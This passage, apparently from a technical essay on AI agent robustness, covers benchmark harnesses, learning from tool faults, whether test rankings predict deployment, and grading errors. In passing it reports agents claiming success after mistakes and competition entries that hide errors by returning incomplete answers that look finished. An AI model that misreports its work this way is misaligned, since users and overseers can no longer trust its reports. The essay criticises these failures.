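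*NovPhy* (2023) reports that the programme defines novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or unstated, in the agent's model of the world. This definition avoids having to decide what was in the training data, but it means the same event can be new for one agent and not for another. A working group sorted novelties by what they change, such as objects, actions, goals or events. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that teams later added easy, medium and hard versions.

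*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives results for an agent that played Monopoly. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simple opponents. An independent evaluator introduced a change during one game and kept it for the rest of the trial. The table shows results with no change and with three of the nine kinds of change, using the programme's labels.

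| Change | Detection rate | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| AN-medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| RN-hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| CN-hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |

The agent did not always win more often under changes it detected more often. It won 82% of games under a change it detected only about a third of the time, but far fewer under another that it detected more often. With CN-hard, it won little more than the 25% expected for each of four equally good players, and it did worse than a competitor that detected the change half as often.

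The agent won more often under two of these changes than it did with no change. It may have adapted, or the new rules may have hurt its opponents more than they hurt the agent. The win rates alone don't show which happened, because each one combines many games. Since the change stays in place from one game to the next, this design would work very well for plotting an adaptation curve and running an erased-experience control.

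### Robots that lose a leg

Robots usually handle damage by identifying it with sensors and then following a plan made for that type of damage. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully et al., 2014) argues that such robots can diagnose only the failures their designers anticipated, and that writing a plan for every possible type of damage is impractical for a complex robot.

Their method lets a robot adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot is used, a computer builds a map that predicts how well each of thousands of behaviours will work. After the damage, the robot uses the map to choose which behaviours to try, and experiments until it finds one that compensates. It adapted in less than two minutes. Without such preparation, trial and error can be very slow. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*,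 note that many reinforcement learning methods need hours on complex robots. Their own method lets the robot learn while it carries out its task, with no human to return it to the start after each attempt, and they report that it recovered most of its ability to move.

Software agents could use the same approach by trying several tools or query formats and keeping whichever works, but skipping the diagnosis is safe only if the agent can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The robots could measure how far they had moved, so they soon found out whether a new gait worked. Many agents have no comparable check. For example, an agent that adds up only half of a sales table gets a total that looks as plausible as the correct one.

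### Learning the rules of a new game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Each environment is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent has to discover what its actions do and how to win, then play further levels that build on what it has learned.

The score measures how efficiently the agent learns. If a human baseline player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level, with a cap for agents that need far fewer actions than people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline player scores 25%. Later levels carry more weight. The designers accepted a game only if at least two of ten people finished every level the first time they played it. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best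 AI model scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports much higher scores for OpenAI's newer model, but the scores depended heavily on the scaffold. ARC Prize tested the model with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The *Standard* harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The *Provider Adapter* harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

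| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the effort settings matched, the gap was 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting, so in this test what the agent kept between steps mattered more than how much it reasoned at each step.

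Both harnesses used the same model, so the gap shows that an agent's ability to adapt depends on its scaffold as well as its weights. The model has to work out the rules of the game, and the scaffold has to keep what the model has worked out. If the scaffold discards the reasoning behind a move, the model may have to repeat that reasoning at the next move or act on incomplete notes. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that the best policy in an uncertain environment generally needs memory. However, the gap doesn't measure only learning, because losing reasoning can also disrupt a plan for a game the agent already understands.

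The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The article reports that with the Standard harness, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so changing only the model also made a very large difference. The Decoder attributes Sol's low score to losing its reasoning after each action, and reports that OpenAI ran its own test with the reasoning kept.

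A harness can also contain the solution instead of helping the agent find one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. In such a case, the harness's designers did much of the adapting before the test began. According to TNW, an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Whether this shows that the agent learned depends on what Nvidia's engineers built into the harness and which games they had seen.

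A high score can also reflect training on similar games, which reduces how much an agent has to learn during the test. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this may have happened with the benchmark's two earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 used the number-to-colour code from those puzzles in its reasoning without being given it. *ARC-AGI-3* keeps most of its games private and makes them different from the public ones.

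Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished them. This is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar environment quickly, but weaker evidence about how it handles tools that change or fail. The games follow fixed rules and show the true result of each action, and it is clear from the start that each game is new. An agent that has used the same sales database for a year first has to detect that something has changed. An evaluator could test how much Astra's later success depends on earlier levels by erasing both its notes and its reasoning at the end of every level.

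### Training on faults or remembering them

*Bench2Robust* compares two ways of helping a small model, Qwen3-4B, handle tool faults better. One is reinforcement learning on tasks with injected faults, which changes the model's weights before use. The other, *Bayesian Tool Memory*, adds text to the prompt without changing the weights. This text lists alternative tools and gives rules, such as retrying at least once before switching. It also includes estimates of how often tasks still succeed after each type of error from each tool.

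If the memory holds α successes and β failures, the estimated probability of recovery is α ÷ (α + β). For example, if both counts start at 1 and the agent then succeeds on six of eight tasks in which a certain tool timed out, the estimate becomes 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. The researchers can update the counts after each task or leave them fixed.

The researchers tested the model on 402 customer-service tasks that were not used in its training, and the memory was updated after each task. The scores below are averages over five repetitions.

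| Version | Working tools | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no memory during the test | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Memory only | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Memory helped considerably more than training, and combining them worked best, but even then the agent lost more than a third of its successes to the faults. Memory made the agent use about 57% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) when there were faults. The benchmark's usual fault rate of 40% per call is extreme. At 5%, the combination raised success from 53.2% to 62.2%.

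This comparison does not fully separate the two methods, because the model had the memory text in its prompt during training. The researchers added the text because the original model recovered so rarely that training had few successes to reward. In a separate comparison, standard reinforcement learning without the memory brought no improvement. The 26.4% therefore reflects what the model retained after the researchers removed the memory.

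Much of the improvement attributed to memory came from written advice rather than experience. A further experiment on all 1,339 tasks comes close to the erased-experience control. The model succeeded on 23.2% of tasks with faults when it had no memory text, and on 33.7% when it had the rules, the list of alternative tools and starting estimates that contained no experience. When the researchers updated those estimates after each task, success rose to 40.8%. So the written advice, which a developer could put in any prompt, added about 10 points, and experience added about 7.

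Those 7 points are more than chance would normally produce with so many tasks, but it isn't clear what the agent learned. The published settings give one set of fault probabilities for all tools, so the agent had no unusually unreliable tool to discover. It may have used the updated estimates to judge which failures were worth a retry, or the estimates may just have made it more persistent. Shuffling the estimates between tools would help distinguish these explanations. If shuffled estimates helped as much as correct ones, the agent would not be using what the memory recorded about each tool.

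### New kinds of fault

*Bench2Robust* uses the same nine fault types in training and testing, so it can't show whether an agent would handle a type of fault it has never met. It does test new subject areas. After training on retail tasks only, and without the memory, the model's success under faults rose by 2.7 points on airline tasks and by 1.5 points on a general test of tool use. The change on telecom tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. *Bench2Robust* describes these gains as small, and each trained model comes from a single training run.

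Zhou and colleagues found partial transfer to unseen faults, since training on other disturbances closed about 27% of the gap that runtime errors caused.

Transfer probably depends on whether the new fault calls for a response the agent already knows. An agent that has learned to retry after a timeout will recover from an unfamiliar error code if a retry clears it, but retrying will not help if a table has been silently truncated. The robot experiments are consistent with this. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues prepared their robot by simulating hundreds of behaviours of an undamaged robot only, and this gave it many behaviours to choose from after it was damaged.

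Evaluators could measure transfer by leaving out one fault type at a time. With nine types, they would train nine models, each on eight types, and test each model on the type left out of its training. They would also train one model on all nine. If full training raised success under schema drift by 10 points and training without schema drift raised it by 6, 60% of the benefit would have carried over. It would be wise to leave out whole groups of related faults too, because a model trained on rate limits and server errors is well prepared for timeouts. A high score on timeouts alone would be weak evidence that it can handle silent faults.

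### What adaptation offers and what can go wrong

The main argument for adaptation is that designers can't list every condition in advance. A fixed policy that has to be safe under every condition may be needlessly cautious, like the agent that always uses the archive and is right only 70% of the time. If a change lasts, the effort of learning about it is spread over many tasks. An adaptive agent can also adjust to users who differ too much for one fixed policy to suit them all.

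Agent B gave wrong answers in 60% of its first tasks after the interface changed, while it was still learning. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does, since later successes don't reverse a wrong payment. A developer can reduce these errors by using a robust policy until the adaptive one is ready. If A handled the first four blocks while B learned, users would get a 70% success rate for four blocks and 80% for the next six, an average of 76%. But this works only if B can learn from A's runs. If B learns only from its own mistakes, the developer has to let it make them, preferably on test data.

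**Corrupted feedback.** The memory in *Bench2Robust* learned from the benchmark's evaluation of each task. An agent in use seldom has such an evaluation, and may have to rely on the absence of an error message or on its own report of success. In Li's experiments, an agent's report of success was a poor indicator of whether it had duplicated an action.

An agent with poor feedback can learn to prefer the worse tool. Suppose database X returns the right total 60% of the time and a plausible but wrong one 40% of the time, while database Y returns the right total 80% of the time and an error otherwise. An agent that counts every reply without an error as a success will record success rates of 100% for X and 80% for Y, so its preference for X will grow stronger as it learns.

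The memory in *Bench2Robust* raised success by 18 to 25 points on timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed replies, but success fell by 4.6 points when the tool returned plausible wrong values. The memory files its estimates by error type, so an agent that doesn't notice a wrong value can't look up the right entry. That may explain the drop, but the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

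Simulated feedback can mislead agents. In *Bench2Robust*, a call that returns an explicit error never takes effect, so repeating it is safe. An agent that has learned from simulated timeouts to resend every request could pay a real refund twice if the first request went through despite the timeout.

Evaluators usually test an agent with an empty memory. After a thousand tasks, two copies of the same release can have different notes and behave differently from each other and from the agent that was tested. Developers can limit this by restricting what experience can change. In *Bench2Robust*, only the recovery estimates change during use, while the rules and the list of alternative tools stay fixed. Developers can also save copies of the memory, rerun a fixed set of tests after each batch of updates, and restore an earlier copy if the results get worse. Those tests should include the old conditions,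 because an agent that has learned to add up "sale_value" may fail if the supplier changes the name back to "amount".

It also helps if people can read what the agent has learned. With the Standard harness, ARC Prize could see Astra's notes, which recorded the rules of each game in shorthand. Scores were much higher with the Provider Adapter, but it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. If an agent with that kind of memory learned something false about a tool, a reviewer would have to infer it from the agent's actions.

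## Whether scores on shifted tests carry over to deployment

Suppose a company tests an agent with injected faults and reworded requests, and the agent gets 80% of the sales reports right. The company would like to conclude that the agent will also get about 80% right in use, or at least that it will do better than a rival that scored 70%. Both conclusions rest on four assumptions:

- The faults and inputs in the test resemble those the agent will meet.
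- Where they differ, scores or rankings carry over from one kind of change to another.
- The company deploys the system it tested.
- The score measures what users need.

Tests don't reproduce future conditions exactly, so using their scores to predict performance in deployment means assuming that the results carry over. A test can accurately predict an agent's *level* of performance, such as a score of 80%, but poorly predict its *ranking* against a rival, or the reverse.

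### When the test has the wrong mix of changes

Suppose agent X handles timeouts well and partial tables badly, while agent Y is more even.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after a timeout | 90% | 75% |
| Correct after a partial table | 30% | 60% |
| Test score, with nine timeouts to every partial table | 84% | 73.5% |
| Score in use, with equal numbers of each | 60% | 67.5% |

Two agents can rank differently in a test and in deployment because the mix of faults differs, even if neither agent has changed. Published tests take their mix from bug reports or the designers' judgement, and neither shows how often each fault occurs in use. If the evaluator publishes a score for each fault, a company can weight those scores to match its own mix. It can't do that with only the total score, and reweighting can't account for faults that the test left out.

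A test can also use real changes but leave out the one that most affects performance. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize 20 kinds of business from photographs of shop fronts in the US, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with one new camera system. Its error rate was 27.2% on new photographs from the same source, 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, 27.7% on photographs from 2017, and 56.7% on photographs from France. A team that had varied only the camera and the year would have concluded that the classifier was robust.

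Results on simulated changes can be a good guide to results on real changes of the same kind. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every method that had helped with artificially damaged images helped with these too. But training on artificially altered images did little for the French shop fronts, where the best of four such methods still got 55.4% wrong. By analogy, an agent's results on injected timeouts may be a fair guide to how it handles real timeouts, but a poor guide to how it handles partial tables.

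### Rankings that hold while levels fall

Suppose three agents score 80%, 70% and 60% on a shifted test, and 55%, 45% and 35% in use. *Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Here every *d* is 0, so ρ is 1, although every agent lost 25 points. A company that chose the top agent chose correctly. But if it planned for one wrong report in five, it will get almost one in two. (If the lower two agents had swapped places in use, ρ would be 0.5, so with few agents a single swap matters a lot.)

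Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two popular test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories). They drew new images from the same sources and gave labellers the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The table shows five of their ImageNet models.

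| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

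A model that scores 80% on the original set should get about 69% on the new one, and a model that scores 75% should get about 63%. Better models lost slightly fewer points, but their error rates can grow by a larger factor. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much weaker model's error rate less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Which of the two is more robust depends on whether one measures points lost or relative growth in errors.

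Recht and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop. Years of tuning might have fitted the models to the original test images, or the new images might be slightly harder. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The researchers could also recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their new images. Hendrycks and colleagues cite later work estimating that correcting for biases in the new set would shrink the drop to 3.6%. Small choices in assembling a test can evidently change scores a good deal.

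The models' order stayed stable partly because their original accuracies varied so widely, from 21% to 83%. AlexNet, for example, was unlikely to overtake ResNet-152. Among the top models, whose accuracies differed by less than a percentage point, the first fell to third and the fourth rose to first. Buyers usually choose among the few best agents, whose rankings are the least dependable.

### Accuracy on the line and its exceptions

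Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern across many more shifts, including ones in satellite images and wildlife photographs. Accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data, whatever the models' design, amount of training data or length of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images in the Camelyon17 dataset.

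Where a line relates models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy under a shift, a developer can test a new model on familiar data and estimate its accuracy under the shift. But fitting the line requires results from several models on labelled examples of that shift. A developer without those results has to assume that a line fitted to some other shift will apply.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on shifted data but is "not decisive". None of the four broad approaches they tested (larger models, self-attention, varied training images and more pretraining data) helped on every kind of shift. They also cite earlier work on language tasks in which accuracy on familiar data did not straightforwardly predict accuracy on shifted data.

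*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features in the inputs, can be enough to make the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar inputs and their accuracy on shifted inputs negative. A model can fit a wrongly labelled example by using irrelevant features, which may barely reduce its accuracy until those features change. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy on familiar inputs would then tend to pick one of the least accurate under the shift.

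Two models with the same score on familiar data can also behave differently under a shift, even if they differ only in the random seed used to train them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source.

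Models that score about the same on ordinary inputs can score differently on shifted ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a standard model with one whose training also included two kinds of altered images. The added images left the error rate on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, at 8.0%, but cut the error rate on paintings, toys and other renditions by nearly 11 points, to 53.2%. The test on ordinary photographs could not have revealed that difference. Similarly, an agent that counts rows after every read and an agent that never does will get the same score on a benchmark that always returns complete tables.

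### Forecasts without the right answers

A company that has just deployed an agent seldom knows the right answers to the agent's new requests, so some researchers have tried to forecast accuracy from unlabelled inputs. A method based on *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) counts how often pairs of models give the same answer. When models' accuracies on familiar and shifted inputs lie on a line, their rates of agreement tend to lie on a similar one. Another method uses the model's confidence. If a model is right on 90% of familiar examples, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of its answers to those examples exceed. If only 75% of its answers to new inputs exceed that level, the forecast accuracy is 75%.

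In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods of forecasting model accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text, using 1,444 trained models. For each method and dataset, they ranked the models by forecast accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (ρ). They call a method effective on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7.

| Type of change | Datasets | Number of effective methods on each dataset |
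|---|---|---|
| Artificial damage, such as blur | 4 | 9, 9, 4, 2 |
| Style, such as drawings for photographs | 5 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 |
| How people collected the data | 8 | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Background | 2 | 9, 1 |
| Camera location | 3 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Demographics | 3 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Other, including time and laboratory batch | 4 | 6, 4, 3, 1 |

The type of change is a weak guide to whether a forecast will work. Yu and colleagues conclude that most methods do well on artificial damage and generally fail on natural changes, but nine methods worked on photographs with unfamiliar natural backgrounds, and only two worked on one of the artificially damaged sets. The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other. However, its ρ was −0.64 on the tissue images from Camelyon17 and −0.53 on a set of chest X-rays, so the models it rated highest on those two datasets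 tended to be the least accurate.

Accuracy forecasts were especially poor when models had learned a misleading shortcut. In one dataset of face photographs, most of the blond people in the training data were women, so models classified blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence will forecast high accuracy for such a model. An agent that adds up only half of a sales table may be just as confident in its total, so the same method could overestimate its accuracy too.

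These results concern classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. They also cover only rankings, so even a ρ near 1 would not show that a forecast of 75% was close to the truth.

### Rankings on agent benchmarks

For agents, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging a leaderboard by its *predictive validity*. The term normally means how well a test score forecasts the outcome it is used to forecast. They use it more narrowly, for the correlation between rankings on the benchmark and rankings on tasks outside the original sample. They would measure it in three ways:

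- rank agents on some of the tasks and compare that ranking with one from randomly chosen held-out tasks;
- rank agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps;
- reword requests, rename equipment, shift dates or add irrelevant details without changing what the agent has to do.

One of their conditions is that ρ should fall below 0.85 in at least two of the three. If it doesn't, they will regard their complaint about leaderboards as refuted. They also propose a score for each agent:

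α × (mean result) − β × (variation in its rank across the shifted tests) − γ × (spread of its results across tasks).

They have not fitted the weights α, β and γ. A mean result and a change in rank are on different scales, so the weights would have to convert between those scales as well as reflect the importance of each measure.

The paper contains no new experiments. It draws on existing benchmarks and on 14 unpublished reports about one industrial benchmark, several of them student projects. In one report, agents passed 84.1% of tasks on bearings and 42.7% on motors. The gap shows that a single average can hide large differences between types of task, but the motor tasks may just be harder. The paper also cites a drop from 80.6% to 48.6% in the same report, but explains it in two different ways. The main text attributes it to vaguely worded requests, while a table attributes it to replacing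 the tools with text retrieval, so the drop isn't reliable evidence of either effect.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites Recht and colleagues as evidence that rankings do not hold under a modest shift, but they found that accuracy fell while the models' order stayed almost exactly the same. The paper also cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between rankings on six agent benchmarks, which it attributes to a study by Bandel and colleagues. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), that study compared five agent architectures and five models, and the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the architecture did. The correlations are between benchmarks, so they don't measure how well any benchmark predicts results in deployment. Two benchmarks may also disagree because they test different skills, in which case each could still predict performance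 on its own kind of work.

### The CODS-2025 challenge

The most direct evidence about agents in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* comes from a competition at the CODS 2025 data science conference. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) compares each team's public score with its score on hidden tasks. The agents answered questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults a chiller's sensors can detect. In the planning track, teams improved how the agent planned its work, while the organizers kept the software that carried out the plan fixed. In the execution track, teams improved that software, while the organizers kept the planning method fixed. Of the 149 registered teams, 24 had a public score above zero.

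| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| ρ between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the ranking carried over fairly well from the public tests to the hidden ones, though the average score fell by 11 points. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the ranking did not carry over at all. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance.

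That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives the execution correlation a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and treats the result as only suggestive. The interval for planning is about 0.35 to 0.87, which includes the proposed threshold of 0.85.

The public and hidden scores also each rest on only 11 tasks, so each task is worth about 9 points. The public leader in the execution track fell from 8 tasks solved to 5, and two other teams rose from 5 to 7. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, chance alone moves its score by about 15 points either way. With that much noise, if the teams' true abilities had a standard deviation of about 8 points, two equally good 11-task tests would have an average correlation of only about 0.2. A correlation near zero could therefore come from short tests rather than from a difference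 between public and hidden tasks.

How submissions were selected may explain some of the fall in planning scores. The organizers took each team's best public submission, and the best of several attempts is usually partly lucky. If chance moved a team's score by 7 points from one attempt to the next, the best of ten would be about 11 points above the team's average. The contrast with execution scores fits this explanation, because teams made more planning submissions and those scores varied more.

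The hidden tasks listed in the paper's appendix are close variants of the public ones, mostly about the same chillers, although the paper describes them as covering unseen classes of equipment. For example, one public task is to identify which faults of Chiller 6 its supply temperature can reveal, and a hidden task is to identify which faults temperature sensors can reveal. The competition therefore mainly tested whether results hold when the request changes slightly.

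### Whether the tested agent is the deployed one

All the teams at CODS used Llama 3 70B, but the ranked teams' combined planning scores ranged from 32.8 to 60.0. That range comes from chance and from each team's scaffold, the prompts and code it wrote around the model. In one of the studies in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, changing how the agent organized its work raised its pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differed even more between scaffolds. A model's score in the evaluator's scaffold is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a customer's.

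Settings that make a model run faster can also change how well it performs, so a test of the full model may not predict how a compressed version will do in deployment. Another of those studies tried several such settings on a model that inspects photographs of equipment. One combination made the model fail all 44 attempts, though a second model still worked with the same settings. But compressing the first model with examples from the relevant field raised its pass rate from 48% to 82% and roughly halved its response time.

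*Beyond Static Leaderboards* recommends that leaderboard entries state the tested system's architecture, reasoning mode, retrieval method, prompt constraints and method of checking answers. A company could use this list to see how much that system differs from its own. It would also need to know about automatic retries and stored notes, since both affect how an agent behaves after a fault.

### Errors in the scoring

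*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) checked whether tool-calling benchmarks grade correctly. Three experts reviewed complete records of 496 tasks, and their verdict differed from the official one on 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Method of scoring | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database state and checks of the wording | 112 | 9.8% |
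| MCP-Atlas | Language-model judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Matching of calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language-model judge | 95 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but this was scored as a failure because the expected answer, $1,628, included flights the customer was cancelling. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this task under Retail, although it concerns flights.) In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting either return. This was scored as a success because the database was unchanged and no rule required the returns.

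Scoring errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. In the τ²-bench sample, the benchmark wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so its success rate was only about 4.5 points too low. The ranking of agents may also stay correct if a scorer is equally strict with all of them. But a scorer that passes runs where the agent did nothing favours inactive agents, and one that requires a particular sequence of steps penalizes agents that find another way.

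Vaghasiya and colleagues tested only one model on each of the four benchmarks, so the audit can't show how often errors change a ranking. Results from their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, show that they can. It passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 of 70 tasks and MiniMax-M3 on 62, but the experts passed both on 66. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' in 95.5% of cases, a higher rate than for the other four benchmarks, but its tasks and models were different, and the researchers have an interest in promoting it.

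Across 23 runs of the same LiveMCPBench setup, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the system had an independent 69% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. So the scores varied about as much as they would if the system didn't reliably pass or fail any task. Both the agent and the judge could vary between runs, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Whatever the cause, a five-point gap between two single runs is little evidence that one agent is better.

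Combining scores can introduce further errors. The CODS organizers combined public and hidden scores out of 100 with a measure of similarity to a reference answer. They gave that measure a weight of 10% but left it on a scale from 0 to 1, so it contributed at most 0.05 points in each track. Putting it on the 100-point scale would have swapped the top two teams. Across 80 plausible ways of combining the scores, the official winner came first in 44%.

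An agent can also score well by behaving in ways that users would not want. The most common approach among the execution entries at CODS was to catch certain errors and continue with partial results. This can be sensible if the agent reports what is missing. Otherwise, it hides the error and the user receives an incomplete answer that looks finished.

### What shifted tests can do

A shifted test can still be useful for rejecting weak agents. Suppose 30% of the agents a company considers are reliable enough, and a test passes 90% of the reliable agents and 40% of the unreliable ones. An agent that fails has only a 7% chance of being reliable. An agent that passes has a 49% chance, so a pass would be a poor basis for approval. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* says of its mildest check that "passes are uninformative, failures are damning". Calling passes uninformative is too strong, since a pass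 in this example raises the chance that an agent is reliable from 30% to 49%.

Shifted tests can also expose particular defects, such as an agent adding up half a table and reporting the result as the full total. A developer can find such a defect even if the test's mix of faults is unrealistic or its average score is inaccurate, and can fix it without knowing how often real tables arrive incomplete.

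The evidence that rankings carry over is strongest when the setting changes little. Recht and colleagues found that classifiers kept their order when the same test was carefully repeated, and the planning results at CODS suggest the same for small changes in the request. A company that compares several agents on its own tools and recent requests, using the scaffold it plans to deploy, can therefore put some trust in large differences between their scores. It has much less reason to trust the ranking for a different kind of work, or to treat the top score as a forecast of performance in deployment.

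### What a direct validation study would need

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that all its proposed checks stay inside one benchmark and that it has no data linking rankings to outcomes in use. It names three outcomes that such data could cover: how often operators override the agent, how many incidents it prevents and how often it raises false alarms. A study could collect them as follows:

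1. Freeze each agent, including its scaffold, settings and stored notes, and record its clean and shifted scores. Publish the forecasts before deployment begins.
2. Assign real tasks to the agents at random. Otherwise, an agent that gets easier requests will look more reliable.
3. Log the faults and unfamiliar inputs that each agent meets, so that the researchers can tell a bad forecast of the agent's behaviour from a bad forecast of the conditions.
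4. Have people who don't know the test scores check a random sample of outcomes, including tasks that nobody complained about. The agent's own report is not a substitute, since agents often report success after a mistake.
5. Compare forecasts with outcomes for both rankings and levels.

The study should also check whether the shifted score predicts outcomes better than the clean score does. If agents behave like the classifiers that Miller and colleagues studied, the clean score may already predict most of the ranking, and the shifted test would add little to that prediction. The shifted test would then be useful for finding defects or estimating performance levels.

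Companies usually deploy only agents that did well in tests, which makes it harder to study whether test scores predict outcomes in deployment. If every deployed agent scored between 85% and 90%, the correlation between scores and outcomes could be close to zero even for a test that is very good at rejecting weak agents. Researchers could safely include weaker agents by having them work on copies of real requests while people or an approved agent handle the originals. This works for reading a sales table but less well for sending a refund, because researchers can't see how the real payment system would have responded.

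The study would need many agents as well as many tasks. If the measured correlation is 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87 with 20 agents and from about 0.57 to 0.80 with 80. Researchers would have to check about 1,100 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and one that succeeds on 75%, if the two worked on different tasks. Measuring failures that occur once in thousands of tasks would require checking far more.

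## What deployed systems show, and how much evidence rare failures demand

Once an agent is deployed, its owner can count real failures instead of forecasting them. *Deployed reliability* is the probability that a system gives acceptable service for a stated period, workload and set of conditions. Suppose a company's agent produces 1,000 sales reports a month, and each has an independent probability *p* of being wrong. The chance of a month with no wrong reports is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. An agent that gets 99.9% of reports right has a 37% chance of an error-free month. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to get no more than about one report in 20,000 wrong.

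A failure count means little unless we also know how many chances the system had to fail. In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues show this with disengagement records from self-driving cars tested on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash.

| Developer | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
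|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, because its cars drove more than 25 times as far as Zoox's.

For an agent, the opportunities could be tasks, tool calls or hours of work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that safety-related failures of flight-control systems are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more useful than a rate per hour. Similarly, a shop would want the number of duplicates per refund, not per conversation. Littlewood and Strigini also note that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, so a rate measured at one company may not hold at the next.

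### The rule of three

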